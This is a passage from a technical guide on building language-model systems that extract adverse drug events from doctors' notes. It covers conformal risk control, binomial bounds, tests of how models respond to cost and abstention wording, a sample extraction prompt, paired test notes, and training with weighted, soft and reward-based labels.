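Conformal risk control avoids the need for accurate probabilities. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced it as a way to keep an average loss below a chosen limit, whatever model produced the scores. Here the loss is the share of a document's events that the system neither records nor flags. The procedure is:

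1. Collect n labelled documents that each contain at least one real event. They should resemble the documents the system will handle, and the team must not have used them to train or recalibrate the score.
2. Run the whole system on them and score every possible event it finds.
3. Start with a threshold of zero, so that the system flags or records everything it has found.
4. Raise the threshold step by step. At each step, work out the share of events missed in each document and average these shares to get the observed miss rate.
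5. Choose the strictest threshold, meaning the highest, at which the following still holds:

n/(n + 1) × observed miss rate + 1/(n + 1) ≤ target

The extra 1/(n + 1) accounts for the next document. Because nothing is known about that document yet, the formula assumes the system will miss every event in it. If the next document is of the same kind as the others, the average miss rate for new documents will be at or below the target.

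With 200 calibration documents containing one event each, the left side of the formula becomes (misses + 1)/201. A 5% target allows nine misses, since 10/201 is just under 5%, and a 1% target allows only one. With fewer than 99 documents, a 1% target cannot be met even with no misses, because 1/(n + 1) is above 1%.

Suppose the ten lowest scores among the 200 real events are 0.0004, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.006, 0.007, 0.009, 0.012 and 0.016. For the 5% target, the threshold can rise to 0.016, which loses the nine events below it. For the 1% target, it can't go above 0.001. Only the order of the scores matters, so a score of 0.001 doesn't have to mean a one in 1,000 chance.

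The cost calculation put the lower threshold at 0.01, the point below which a review is no longer worth its cost, while conformal risk control gives the highest threshold that keeps omissions within a limit. The team can use the smaller of the two values, because lowering the threshold never adds omissions. In this example, that means 0.01 for the 5% target and 0.001 for the 1% target. At 0.001, reviewers may have to read far more passages than the costs alone would justify. If that seems excessive, either the target is too strict or the team has set the cost of a missed event too low.

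In *CARE* (2026), a system for checking AI-written medical summaries, Bedi, Lin and colleagues assign zero loss to a document with no omissions. This is legitimate if the target is an average over all documents, but it would be misleading for rare adverse events, because the many documents without events would lower the average. If 100 of 1,000 calibration documents contained one event each and the rest contained none, a 5% target would allow 49 misses, almost half of all the events. The procedure above therefore uses only documents that contain an event.

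CARE, which points reviewers to important source sentences that seem to be missing from a summary, also gives an idea of the workload. Bedi and colleagues aimed to leave at most 15% of omissions unflagged, and the average on held-out documents was between 2% and 10%. To achieve this, the system flagged between 26% and 72% of all source sentences, with the largest shares in long documents with heavily compressed summaries. A doctor's note is much shorter, but a drug safety team would probably also want a stricter target.

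### When the guarantee fails

The calibration documents and the new ones must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new drug, a new hospital or a redesigned reporting form can break this assumption. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a related conformal method produced sets of possible diagnoses that should have contained the right answer for 90% of patients. Four of the five models met that target on data like those used for calibration. On patients from another source, coverage fell below 30% for every model. Kotte found that a fixed threshold missed its error target in 14 of 16 transfers from one dataset to another.

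Recalibrating on the new kind of document can restore the guarantee. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a paper on unsupported citations in AI-written research summaries, reports that this worked but required more human review. A newly launched drug, though, may have no labelled cases to recalibrate on. A team could send every report on the drug to a reviewer until it has enough labelled cases.

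The loss must also change in only one direction as the threshold moves. The share of missed events meets this condition because lowering the threshold can only add flags. The error rate among cases the model decides by itself can rise or fall as cases drop out, so it does not meet the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to such losses.

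A filter added after calibration can also undo the guarantee. If the team sets its threshold and then decides to hide flags on events already listed in the drug's label, it loses some real events that the calculation had counted as caught. Bedi and colleagues make the same point about their system, which uses two conditions for flagging a sentence and has to calibrate them together.

Events that the model never lists are again the most serious problem. They remain missed even at a threshold of zero, but the theory applies only if the most inclusive setting already meets the target. If the miss rate at that setting were 16%, like that of Ludwig and colleagues' final system, no threshold could meet a 5% target.

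Counting misses against all 200 calibration events would reveal this, because about 32 of them would be missing at every threshold. If a team counts misses only among the events the model listed, it might choose a threshold that loses 5% of those events and report a 5% miss rate when the true rate is about 20%. The reference labels therefore have to come from people who read the source text, not from a corrected version of the model's list.

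The conformal method that Shrestha and Kim used has a similar gap, because it limits only the share of wrong entries among those the system accepts. In the radiology reports, it sent a reviewer every finding that the models had labelled as uncertain. But the two models had failed to extract 35% and 42% of the uncertain findings with the right words and label, and a limit on wrong entries doesn't reduce those failures.

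### What an average leaves out

Even when all the assumptions hold, a 5% target is an average over every kind of event. If ten of the 200 calibration events are cases of liver failure, the nine permitted misses could all be among them, and the system could meet its target while missing 90% of the most serious events. A separate threshold for each important group would prevent this, but each group would then need its own calibration documents, at least 19 for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. Collecting enough documents for a rare reaction could take years. Until then, flagging every possible case is safer.

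The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object that a clinic calibrates once and then uses the result on many patients. They tested conformal prediction on tissue images, aiming to include the right answer 90% of the time. With calibration sets of ten images, 19% of the sets gave a rate below 85%, but the problem disappeared with 200 images.

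With a missed-event target of 5% and 200 calibration documents, there is about a one in ten chance that the chosen threshold's true miss rate is above 7%, according to the formula that Kladny and colleagues give for a single calibration set.

### A bound for a single calibration set

A binomial bound deals with this kind of bad luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used one to limit selective error, which is the error rate among the cases that a model decides without a human. If the model makes k errors in m such cases, the upper bound b is the solution of

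Σ C(m, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, with the sum running from j = 0 to k

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. Setting δ to 0.05 gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below b.

Selective error is the wrong quantity to limit when omissions matter most, because it counts false alarms and omissions equally and excludes events in passages where the model abstained. In the earlier example of 1,000 passages, the model decided 890 by itself and made 15 errors (ten false alarms and five omissions), for a selective error of 1.7%. If all 15 errors had been omissions, the selective error would have been the same, but there would have been three times as many omissions.

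The same formula works for omissions if m is the number of real events and k the number missed. It is stricter than the conformal rule:

| | Conformal rule | Binomial bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Average miss rate over possible calibration sets | Miss rate of the threshold actually tested |
| Misses allowed in 200 events, 5% target | 9 | 4 |
| Misses allowed in 200 events, 1% target | 1 | Target out of reach |
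| Fewest events needed, 5% target | 19 | 59 |
| Fewest events needed, 1% target | 99 | 299 |

These binomial figures apply to one threshold the team fixed before looking at the data. Trying several thresholds and keeping the best one makes a good result more likely to occur by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds tried. With eight thresholds and 200 events, the number of misses allowed for a 5% target falls from four to two. Bedi and colleagues avoid the division by fixing the order of the tests in advance. They start with the most inclusive setting, move towards stricter ones and stop at the first that fails.

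## Instructing a model to be cautious, and testing whether it is

Before calibrating any scores, a team will probably try the simpler step of writing the costs into the prompt, with an instruction such as "Missing an event is 20 times as costly as a false alarm" (the ratio of the illustrative costs, 100 and 5). A person given this instruction would record doubtful events more readily than someone who thought the two errors were equally bad. The published tests give little reason to assume that a language model will do the same.

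### Writing the costs into the prompt

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested four models on 768 short patient descriptions from a public diabetes dataset. The models were a small and a large version each of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all free to download. Each description listed a woman's age, glucose level and other measurements, and the model had to answer HIGH or LOW for her risk of developing diabetes. The prompt included a sentence, in one of three phrasings, stating how bad a missed patient was relative to a false alarm. The 11 ratios tested ranged from a missed patient being 20 times as bad, through the two being equally bad, to a false alarm being 20 times as bad.

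The researchers measured how strongly each model leaned towards one answer:

z = ln(P(HIGH) / P(LOW))

A positive z favours HIGH. If missed patients become more costly, z should rise, and if false alarms become more costly, it should fall. The mirror test checks both:

- z at 20:1 minus z at 2:1 should be positive (missed patients cost more).
- z at 1:20 minus z at 1:2 should be negative (false alarms cost more).

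A model passes if its results for most patients move in the right direction on each side. Testing only one side would be misleading, because a model might react to the larger number regardless of which error it describes, which is almost exactly what the small Qwen model did.

| Model and phrasing | Missed patients cost more (should rise) | False alarms cost more (should fall) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
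| Llama 70B, original phrasing | +0.71 | −0.24 | Pass |
| Qwen 32B, original phrasing | +0.46 | −0.67 | Pass |
| Qwen 7B, original phrasing | +0.27 | +0.27 | Fail |
| Qwen 32B, "A missed diagnosis is [X]-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert" | −1.45 | +0.08 | Fail |

Only the first two of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing passed. In the last row, raising the cost of a missed diagnosis from 2 to 20 cut the odds of a HIGH answer by about three-quarters, and the model shifted toward HIGH for only two of the 768 patients. A drug safety team that used such a sentence to warn against omissions would make them more likely.

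The result also depends on which ratios are compared. When Liu and colleagues compared a ratio of 10 with a ratio of 2, the large Llama model passed with all three phrasings.

The coherence test uses all five ratios on each side (2, 3, 5, 10 and 20) and asks whether z moves in order. Its measure is Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Suppose z for one patient is −1.2, −0.9, −1.0, −0.6 and −0.1 as the cost of missing her rises. Five values make ten pairs, and only the second and third are in the wrong order, so τ is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. The study used a version called τ_b, which also allows for ties. The two combinations that passed the mirror test had a positive τ on both sides for 78% and 85% of patients. For the other ten combinations, the share ranged from 0.1% to 38%.

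Neither test measures whether the response is large enough. By the threshold formula FP / (FP + FN), if a missed case becomes ten times as bad, the odds at which a model answers HIGH should fall by a factor of ten, or 2.3 on this scale. The best average response was 0.71. The comparison is rough, since a model's preference for a word may not follow a probability scale, but it gives no reason to think that "20 times" has its literal effect.

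With no mention of costs, all four models leaned towards HIGH. The large Llama model, for example, identified 93% of the women who developed diabetes and wrongly flagged 53% of the others. Adding a sentence that said the two errors were equally costly moved every model towards LOW, and it cut the large Llama model's odds of answering HIGH for the typical patient by about two-thirds. The researchers also tried adding a plain hint to err towards high or low when uncertain. This spread the results further apart, but the results for different cost ratios favouring the same answer still did not separate clearly.

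Probes of the models' internal activity could identify which error the prompt described as worse, and could estimate the risk of diabetes about as well as standard statistical methods. The models therefore represented both the relative costs and the risk, but they rarely combined them correctly.

These are small or mid-sized models from 2024 that had to answer in one word without reasoning first, so a current model may do better. But a team doesn't need to depend on that. If the model scores each possible event and an ordinary program compares the score with 0.01 and 0.80, the costs are applied exactly as written, regardless of phrasing.

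### Running the tests on an extraction prompt

A team that still wants to state costs in its prompt can rerun both tests on its own material:

1. Collect about 100 doubtful passages, such as "wasn't right". They need no labels, because the tests look only at the direction of change. Leave out passages that the model already scores close to 0 or 1, since their scores have little room to move.
2. Show the model the whole note, mark the passage and ask whether to record it as a possible adverse event. Allow only "yes" or "no".
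3. Add the cost sentence at each of the 11 ratios and calculate z from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If the service hides these, run each prompt at least 20 times and use the share of "yes" answers.
4. Apply the mirror test. "Yes" should become more likely as a missed event costs more, and less likely as a false alarm costs more.
5. Calculate τ for each passage, separately for the two sides. On the false-alarm side, order the ratios from 1:20 to 1:2, so that a correct response gives a positive τ there too.
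6. Repeat everything with two rewordings of the cost sentence, and run the passages once without it.

With 100 passages, this takes 3,400 calls, or 68,000 if each prompt needs 20 runs. The condition without a cost sentence takes few calls and is easy to forget, but it would show whether merely mentioning costs makes "no" more likely, as it made LOW more likely in the diabetes study.

### Giving the model a way to abstain

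An instruction can also offer the model a way to avoid choosing. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested how readily 17 models would use it. They took multiple-choice questions from two medical examination collections and from a set of difficult real cases published by the journal JAMA. They replaced the correct answer with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", so the substituted phrase was always the right choice.

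On the JAMA cases, with three wrong answers to choose from, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" just over 50% of the time, the highest rate of any model. With the same cases and wrong answers each time, it chose "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time.

The slight difference in meaning between "None of the above" and "I don't know" doesn't excuse the drop. A model that has ruled out every answer has good reason to prefer "None of the above", but the model that stopped choosing "I don't know" chose a wrong diagnosis instead.

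GPT-5.2 also abstained less often when there were more wrong answers to choose from. With "None of the above" as an option, it abstained in 84% of the JAMA cases when there was one wrong answer and in 51% when there were three. When the correct answer was among the options, its accuracy fell much less, from 90% to 79%. An extraction prompt with a long list of event terms could similarly make the model more likely to choose "Malaise" for a remark that fits no term.

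In another version, models could choose "None of the above" if they had ruled out all the answers or "I don't know" if they were unsure. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in under 1% of cases. Across the 17 models, "I don't know" averaged 5% to 9% of choices on the three sets of questions, while wrong answers averaged 52% to 71%.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) reports a seemingly more hopeful result, though the two studies tested different things. In its tests on the MedAbstain benchmark, adding an explicit option to abstain increased both abstention and the models' measured uncertainty more than removing a key fact from the question did.

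| | Guo and colleagues | Machcha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Removed | Still in the list |
| Is abstaining right? | Always | Usually only when a key fact is missing |
| Main comparison | Three wordings of the option; accuracy with the answer present | The same question without the option |
| Finding | Models abstain far too seldom | Models abstain more than when they have no such option |

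Both findings can be true. Without an option to abstain, a model's abstention rate is zero, so any use of the option counts as an increase. Part of the rise in uncertainty may also come from adding the option, because the study measured uncertainty by the number of answers the model could not rule out, and the option adds one more candidate. For GPT-4.1 nano, the average rose by exactly one in some runs, from 5.71 to 6.71.

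Abstention rates varied greatly between models. On one set of questions, with a key fact missing and no worked examples in the prompt, a small Qwen 2.5 model abstained 45% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B abstained 3% of the time, and four GPT models never abstained. Those zeros need checking, because some GPT-4o results are identical to four decimal places whether or not the key fact was included. The prompt may also have discouraged abstention, since it told models that one option was correct and asked for their "best effort".

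In a small comparison with human judgement, annotators looked at 49 questions that were each missing a fact and decided that a clinician should abstain on 38 of them. Qwen models abstained on seven questions and were right on five, giving a precision of 71% and a recall of 13%. Recall matters far more for drug safety, because the models answered the other 33 of those 38 questions when the text couldn't support an answer.

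Stressing the stakes does not appear to solve the problem either. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedQAbstain, a benchmark that also removes the correct answer. It offers "I abstain" as an option and presents the choice as safety-critical, with clinical consequences. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and left only the answers.

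Reasoning does not reliably make a model more careful either. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, asking models to think step by step raised abstention by 2 to 9 percentage points on average. Machcha and colleagues found that switching on the built-in reasoning of Qwen models slightly lowered abstention. One of these models, Qwen3 14B, abstained on 24% of questions without reasoning and 13% with it.

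### Separating "ask" from "defer"

"Abstain" can mean asking the doctor a question, as with the husband's remark, or sending the case to a reviewer who can look at the original, as with a garbled scan. Yang and Wu (2026) gave models both options in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*. They showed the models 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the available evidence on each of 50 synthetic patients, which made 200 situations. In each, the model could diagnose the patient, ask for one more piece of information or hand the case to a clinician. It was not told how much evidence remained.

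The three models, 2026 versions from the Qwen, Gemini and GPT families, chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with all the evidence, at least two of them chose differently for 37 of the 50 patients. Qwen requested more information in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the evidence, and still did so in 50% when it had all of it. With all the evidence, Gemini requested more in 6% of cases and GPT in 2%. A prompt that makes one model suitably careful may therefore make another request information it doesn't need, so a team has to repeat its tests whenever it changes models.

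For Qwen, the researchers also ran a version in which it could only decide or abstain.

| Qwen's final result in 200 situations | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

More cases changed outcome than the totals show. With the extra choice, the model avoided 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses but made 12 new ones in other cases. It also lost 43 of its 105 correct diagnoses and gained 15 in cases where it had previously abstained. At the illustrative costs, sending 29 more cases to a person would be well worth it if it reliably prevented two missed events, but a difference of two in 200 could easily be chance.

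Qwen made a diagnosis more often when it chose which fact to see, but its diagnoses were not clearly more accurate. It made a diagnosis 68% of the time after choosing a fact, compared with 57% after seeing a random one. Of those diagnoses, 65% were correct after a chosen fact and 67% after a random one.

The separation is still useful in pharmacovigilance because a question goes to the reporter, who may take days to answer, while a deferred passage goes to a reviewer, who can look at it today. Separate labels also reveal a model's habits, such as Qwen's repeated requests for evidence that did not exist, which a single "abstain" label would have hidden. An extraction model might similarly ask for something already in the note, such as when the woman began taking drug A, so a reviewer should see the questions before anyone phones the doctor.

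### From exam questions to doctors' notes

These five studies tested diagnosis, risk classification and exam questions, not extraction. An extraction model may be less likely to guess, because the answer is usually in the source text and the model need not infer a disease. It also has no list of plausible wrong answers to choose from unless the team supplies one. But multiple-choice questions force a model to respond to every item, whereas an extraction model can leave out the husband's remark entirely, and then no wording of the flag will help.

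The closest evidence from clinical text suggests similar limits. *Possible or Definite?* found that instructions did not fully preserve the writer's uncertainty. In Swaminathan and colleagues' study, the useful abstention came from thresholds, not from an instruction to the model.

Results for small models are also a poor guide to how the strongest current models behave. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 on 900 cases in Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a diagnostic safety benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in three of the studies above, scored −116.6, worse than a policy of escalating every patient. But more accurate models are not always more cautious. In an X-ray test that penalised confident mistakes and gave zero for "I don't know", Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy but Claude Fable 5 led on reliable and safe answers, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously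 confident even when they're wrong*.

With the right support, models can also ask clarifying questions much more often. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), a trade magazine, describes a framework called BODHI that raised one model's rate of asking them from under 8% to 97%. But a model that asks 97% of the time may be asking many questions that nobody needs, as Qwen did, so the rate means little unless the model is also tested on clear cases.

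### A prompt for the note

The following prompt avoids the wordings that caused problems in these studies. It leaves out cost ratios and any claim that one answer must be correct, and it describes each flag as a fact about the text instead of an admission of ignorance. The flag wording is based on the finding that "None of the above" did much better than "I don't know", and a team should test it on its own notes.

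> Read the whole note. List every passage that could describe harm to a patient, including vague remarks and remarks by relatives, and copy the exact words. Give each event a status: present, absent, possible, hypothetical or unclear. Doubt about the cause does not change the status. List every cause the writer suggests, without choosing between them. Then choose one action. Choose RECORD if the text states that the event happened, and put past events under medical history. Choose NEGATIVE FINDING if the text states that the event did not happen. Choose ASK REPORTER if the text leaves open what happened, or whether anything did, and the doctor, patient or family could say. Write the question. Choose SEND TO REVIEWER if the words are garbled, contradictory or unfamiliar, or if no other action fits. Give the reason. Do not leave out an event because its cause is unknown or it seems minor. Do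 not fill gaps by guessing. Do not ask for anything the note already states.

For the shared note, the statuses and the question for the doctor should match those from the labelling instruction. The liver result and the rash get RECORD, the denial of jaundice gets NEGATIVE FINDING, and the husband's remark gets ASK REPORTER.

The full record also needs the fields for time, person and position in the text. A separate yes/no question can supply the score for each event. If the prompt repeatedly fails on one kind of passage, rewording it may not be enough, and the team may have to train the model to handle such passages.

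### Paired test notes

A single test note can make a model look better than it is, because a model that flags everything will handle "wasn't right" correctly and one that records everything will catch the liver result. Pairs of notes that differ in one detail reveal both habits. In the first four pairs below, the quoted words replace or are added to the matching part of the shared note, and everything else stays the same. In the last two, only the prompt changes.

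| What differs | Version 1 | Version 2 | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge about the cause | "LFTs 3x normal today" | "LFTs 3x normal today, ?drug vs viral" | The virus joins the possible causes; the liver result stays present |
| Hedge about the event | "Hepatitis since starting drug B" | "?Hepatitis since starting drug B" | Hepatitis goes from present to possible, and from RECORD to ASK REPORTER |
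| Negation | "Denies jaundice" | "Reports jaundice" | Jaundice goes from absent to present |
| Apparent negation | "No jaundice" | "No change in jaundice" | Jaundice goes from absent to present |
| Stated cost | A missed event costs twice as much as a false alarm | It costs 20 times as much | Scores for doubtful passages rise; clear entries stay the same |
| Wording of the cost | "20 times as costly" | "20-fold more serious" | Nothing changes |

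The model passes a pair only if it gets both versions right and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. A hedge added to one finding can also change how the model records nearby findings. For example, the model fails if adding "?" before "Hepatitis" also changes the liver result from present to possible.

The direction of each failure also matters. Recording "?Hepatitis" as present is a false alarm, which is far less harmful than an omission, where the model records it as absent or drops it. Two prompts with the same pass rate can therefore differ greatly in safety, and the team should choose between them by the total harm their failures would cause.

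Six pairs are enough to reject a bad prompt but too few to approve a good one. By the binomial arithmetic used for thresholds, a team needs 59 varied pairs of one type without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate for such pairs is below 5%. Fifty-nine copies of the jaundice pair with different diseases would not be varied enough, because they would test little besides the word "denies". For better variety, a clinician can take sentences from real notes on old cases, change one word in each, and write down what should happen to the record.

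The team should test the names of the actions the same way. It can run the whole set three times, naming the last action SEND TO REVIEWER, then TEXT UNCLEAR, then I NEED ASSISTANCE. If the capture rate falls with one of these names, as abstention did for GPT-5.2, the team should drop that name and test more wordings of the others before relying on them.

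## Training a model to flag ambiguous text

If a model keeps missing remarks such as "wasn't right" however the team words the prompt, the team can train it on notes that people have labelled. Supervised training adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct record for each note more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own records, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring records more likely. Both methods can take into account how serious each error is.

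### Weighting missed events

Suppose the model gives each passage a score q for the probability of a real event. Standard training minimises the log loss, which is −ln q if the event is real and −ln(1 − q) if it is not. To reduce omissions, a team might multiply the loss on real events by a weight w. If passages of a certain kind describe a real event with probability p, their average loss is then

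−w × p × ln q − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

and the score that minimises it is

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

The weight multiplies the odds of an event by w. With w = 20, the ratio of the illustrative costs, a true probability of 0.05 becomes 1 / (1 + 0.95), or 0.51, so a model that records everything above 0.5 will record that event. The 0.5 cutoff then corresponds to a true probability of 1/21, or 0.048, which is the right threshold when no reviewer is available.

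The decision is correct, but the score is no longer a probability. A team that applies the two thresholds of 0.01 and 0.80 to weighted scores will make mistakes in both directions:

| Passage | True probability | Score with w = 20 | Correct action | Action based on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Denies jaundice" | 0.004 | 0.07 | Leave out | Flag |
| "wasn't right" | 0.30 | 0.90 | Flag | Record |
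| "LFTs 3x normal today" | 0.97 | 0.998 | Record | Record |

The husband's remark would go into the record without review. The formula p = q / (q + w(1 − q)) converts the scores back, but the results are only as accurate as the scores the model has learned.

It is usually simpler to train without weights and adjust the thresholds afterwards, because the team can then change the penalties it sets without retraining. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives a rule for setting thresholds this way that also allows for reviewers' mistakes.

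Building error penalties into training makes more sense when a system has to output a category instead of a score. The Immune Epitope Database's abstract classifier was trained with a penalty of 5, set by the curators, for putting a high-priority paper in a low-priority topic, where nobody would read it. According to *Cost sensitive hierarchical document classification to triage PubMed abstracts for manual curation*, this cut these errors from 987 to 467 among 22,833 abstracts. The number of low-priority papers in high-priority topics rose from 800 to 1,578, or about one and a half unnecessary readings for each high-priority paper recovered.

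To keep diabetes papers out of the vague topic "Other", the curators attached a high penalty to it, and the classifier almost stopped using it. Of the 79 papers that belonged there, the classifier correctly placed only nine, down from 42 without the penalties. An extraction model would probably stop using the status "unclear" in the same way if training penalized it heavily.

### What to do with uncertain labels

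A loss function for yes/no labels has no obvious way to handle "possible". The best-known comparison of ways to treat such labels is in *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019). The researchers used a program to label 14 findings in chest X-ray reports as positive, negative or uncertain. They then trained models to detect the findings in the images, treating the uncertain labels in five different ways. The table gives the AUROC for three findings: atelectasis (partly collapsed lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

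| Treatment of uncertain labels | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 |
| Treat as negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 |
| Treat as positive | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 |
| Replace with the predictions of a model that ignored them | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 |
| Make a separate class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 |

No single way of treating uncertain labels was best for every finding. With only 200 X-rays for the comparison, the gap between best and worst was statistically significant for atelectasis and cardiomegaly but not for consolidation or the two other findings tested. How radiologists write helps explain the differences. "Possible atelectasis" usually meant that atelectasis was likely, so treating it as positive helped. Reports often said "atelectasis versus consolidation", which made both findings uncertain, but the radiologists who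 later examined the images often found atelectasis alone. Many uncertain cardiomegaly labels came from borderline cases, such as "minimal cardiac enlargement", and a separate class for uncertain labels let the model learn what those cases look like.

These results don't transfer directly to extraction, because an X-ray model isn't given the hedged text. An extraction model is, and if its training labels mark "?hepatitis" as negative, it learns to leave out every event written that way. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026), which still uses the CheXpert treatments, shows how many labels this choice can change. Its test set had 424 positive labels for five findings when uncertain ones counted as positive, and 297 when they counted as negative. For fluid in the lungs, the number fell from 45 to 20.

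Ignoring uncertain labels can discard most of the suspected cases. In the CheXpert training data, pneumonia was uncertain in 15,658 studies and positive in 4,576, so ignoring the uncertain ones would leave fewer than a quarter of the suspected cases. For extraction, treating uncertain labels as a separate class is the natural choice, since the record already has a "possible" status.

Other researchers replaced uncertain labels with a number between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive). *A two-step explainable approach for COVID-19 computer-aided diagnosis from chest x-ray images* (2021) used 0.5. Compared with a model that ignored uncertain labels, it reported an AUROC 0.01 to 0.03 higher on four findings and 0.01 lower on the fifth. *Chest X-Rays Image Classification from beta-Variational Autoencoders Latent Features* (2021) describes drawing a random value above 0.5 for each uncertain label. Both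 methods treat "probable hepatitis" and "cannot exclude hepatitis" alike, although a doctor means different things by them.

### Soft labels from several annotators

A soft label replaces the arbitrary number with the share of annotators who chose the label. If one of three annotators reads "wasn't right" as an adverse event, the target is 0.33 instead of 0. The log loss with a target t is −t ln q − (1 − t) ln(1 − q), which is lowest when the model's predicted probability q equals t, so the model learns to predict that share.

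Soft labels help most with passages that few people would call an event. Suppose one annotator in 20 would read a certain kind of remark as an event. The average soft label for these remarks is then 0.05, well above the 0.01 needed for a flag. A majority vote of three annotators would mark only about 0.7% of them as events, because at least two of the three must see an event. A model trained on majority labels would therefore score these remarks at about 0.007 and leave them out.

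CheXpert's reference labels lost information in this way. The radiologists chose between present, likely, unlikely and absent, but the researchers reduced these ratings to positive or negative and took a majority vote. A finding that every radiologist rated unlikely therefore got the same label as one they all rated absent.

The share of annotators who think a text reports an event can differ from the probability that the event happened. Three annotators may all think that "wasn't right" describes some harm, but a phone call to the doctor may reveal that the patient was only annoyed. Where follow-up answers exist, the team can use them to recalibrate the scores.

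### Making ambiguous notes

Real notes may not contain enough ambiguous passages, but a team can make more by changing clear ones. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, started with questions that depended on two paragraphs among several irrelevant ones. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, always leaving eight paragraphs.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) also kept prompt length roughly constant. Each complete prompt described a case, such as a student who might drop out, and stated the cost of each possible mistake. In the incomplete versions, an irrelevant sentence of similar length replaced one or both costs, and the model had to name what was missing instead of making a decision. If the incomplete prompts had been shorter, the model could have learned to look for short prompts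 instead of missing facts.

In the doctor's note, "LFTs 3x normal today" could become "LFTs taken 9am today", which is the same length but gives no result. The correct status changes from present to unclear, and the model should ask what the result was. Training on both versions teaches the model to respond to the missing result rather than to the abbreviation or the question mark that follows.

Yamin and colleagues found that models trained on incomplete cases to spot missing information made worse decisions on complete ones. They therefore used one model to check for gaps and another to decide the complete cases, and this combination gave the best overall accuracy for five of the six small models tested. An extraction system that already makes two calls, like Ludwig and colleagues', could use a different model for each.

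Artificial ambiguity also tends to be too obvious. If a program makes its examples by inserting "possible" or a question mark, the model may learn only those cues. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) describes the same weakness in rule-based labelling programs, which find explicit hedges but often miss uncertainty expressed in other ways. Vague remarks such as "wasn't right" contain no hedge, so the team should include examples of them from real notes. It should also keep its paired test notes out of the training data.

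### Teaching the decision itself

A model can also learn to work out the costs before it decides. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to write out the expected cost of a mistake, compare it with the cost of asking a person, and then choose. Each case came with a statement of how accurate a simple prediction method was on similar cases. At ratios of error cost to review cost from 2 to 50, the trained model made the lower-cost choice every time, except for one tie. It also did so on a dataset not used in training. Before training, it had chosen correctly 64% of the time when the prompt stated a ratio of 4, or 79% when it could also reason at length.

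When the researchers removed the accuracy statement, the trained model's score fell to about 84% because the model made up its own figure. It had learned to compare a score with two thresholds, which an ordinary program can already do, but it hadn't learned to estimate how likely it was to be wrong, which is harder for a remark like "wasn't right".

Training a model to make this decision can also damage its other abilities. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, taught models to say whether they could solve a problem or should pass it on. Supervised training on the bare answers cut the models' average performance to 34% of its original level in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning caused no such loss. A team that trains an extraction model to flag ambiguous text should therefore check that it still finds as many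 events as before.

A model can flag about the right number of passages and still flag the wrong ones. In one test by Yang and colleagues, a model trained on explanations from a stronger model chose to solve 82.4% of the problems itself, almost the same as the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79% of its individual decisions were right, compared with 88% after reinforcement learning.

### Turning the costs into rewards

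In reinforcement learning, the illustrative costs become negative rewards, with a charge f for each flag:

| Action | Real event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 0 | −5 |
| Leave out | −100 | 0 |
| Flag | −f | −f |

A model that maximises its average reward will flag different events depending on the charge:

| Charge for a flag | Probabilities at which the model should flag |
|---|---|
| 0 | All |
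| 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.03 to 0.40 |
| 5 | None |

If training does not penalize flags, flagging is never worse than the alternatives and is better whenever there is any doubt, so the model learns to flag everything. A penalty of 1, the cost of a review, gives the two thresholds derived earlier. If the penalty is above the limit of about 4.8, the model stops flagging.

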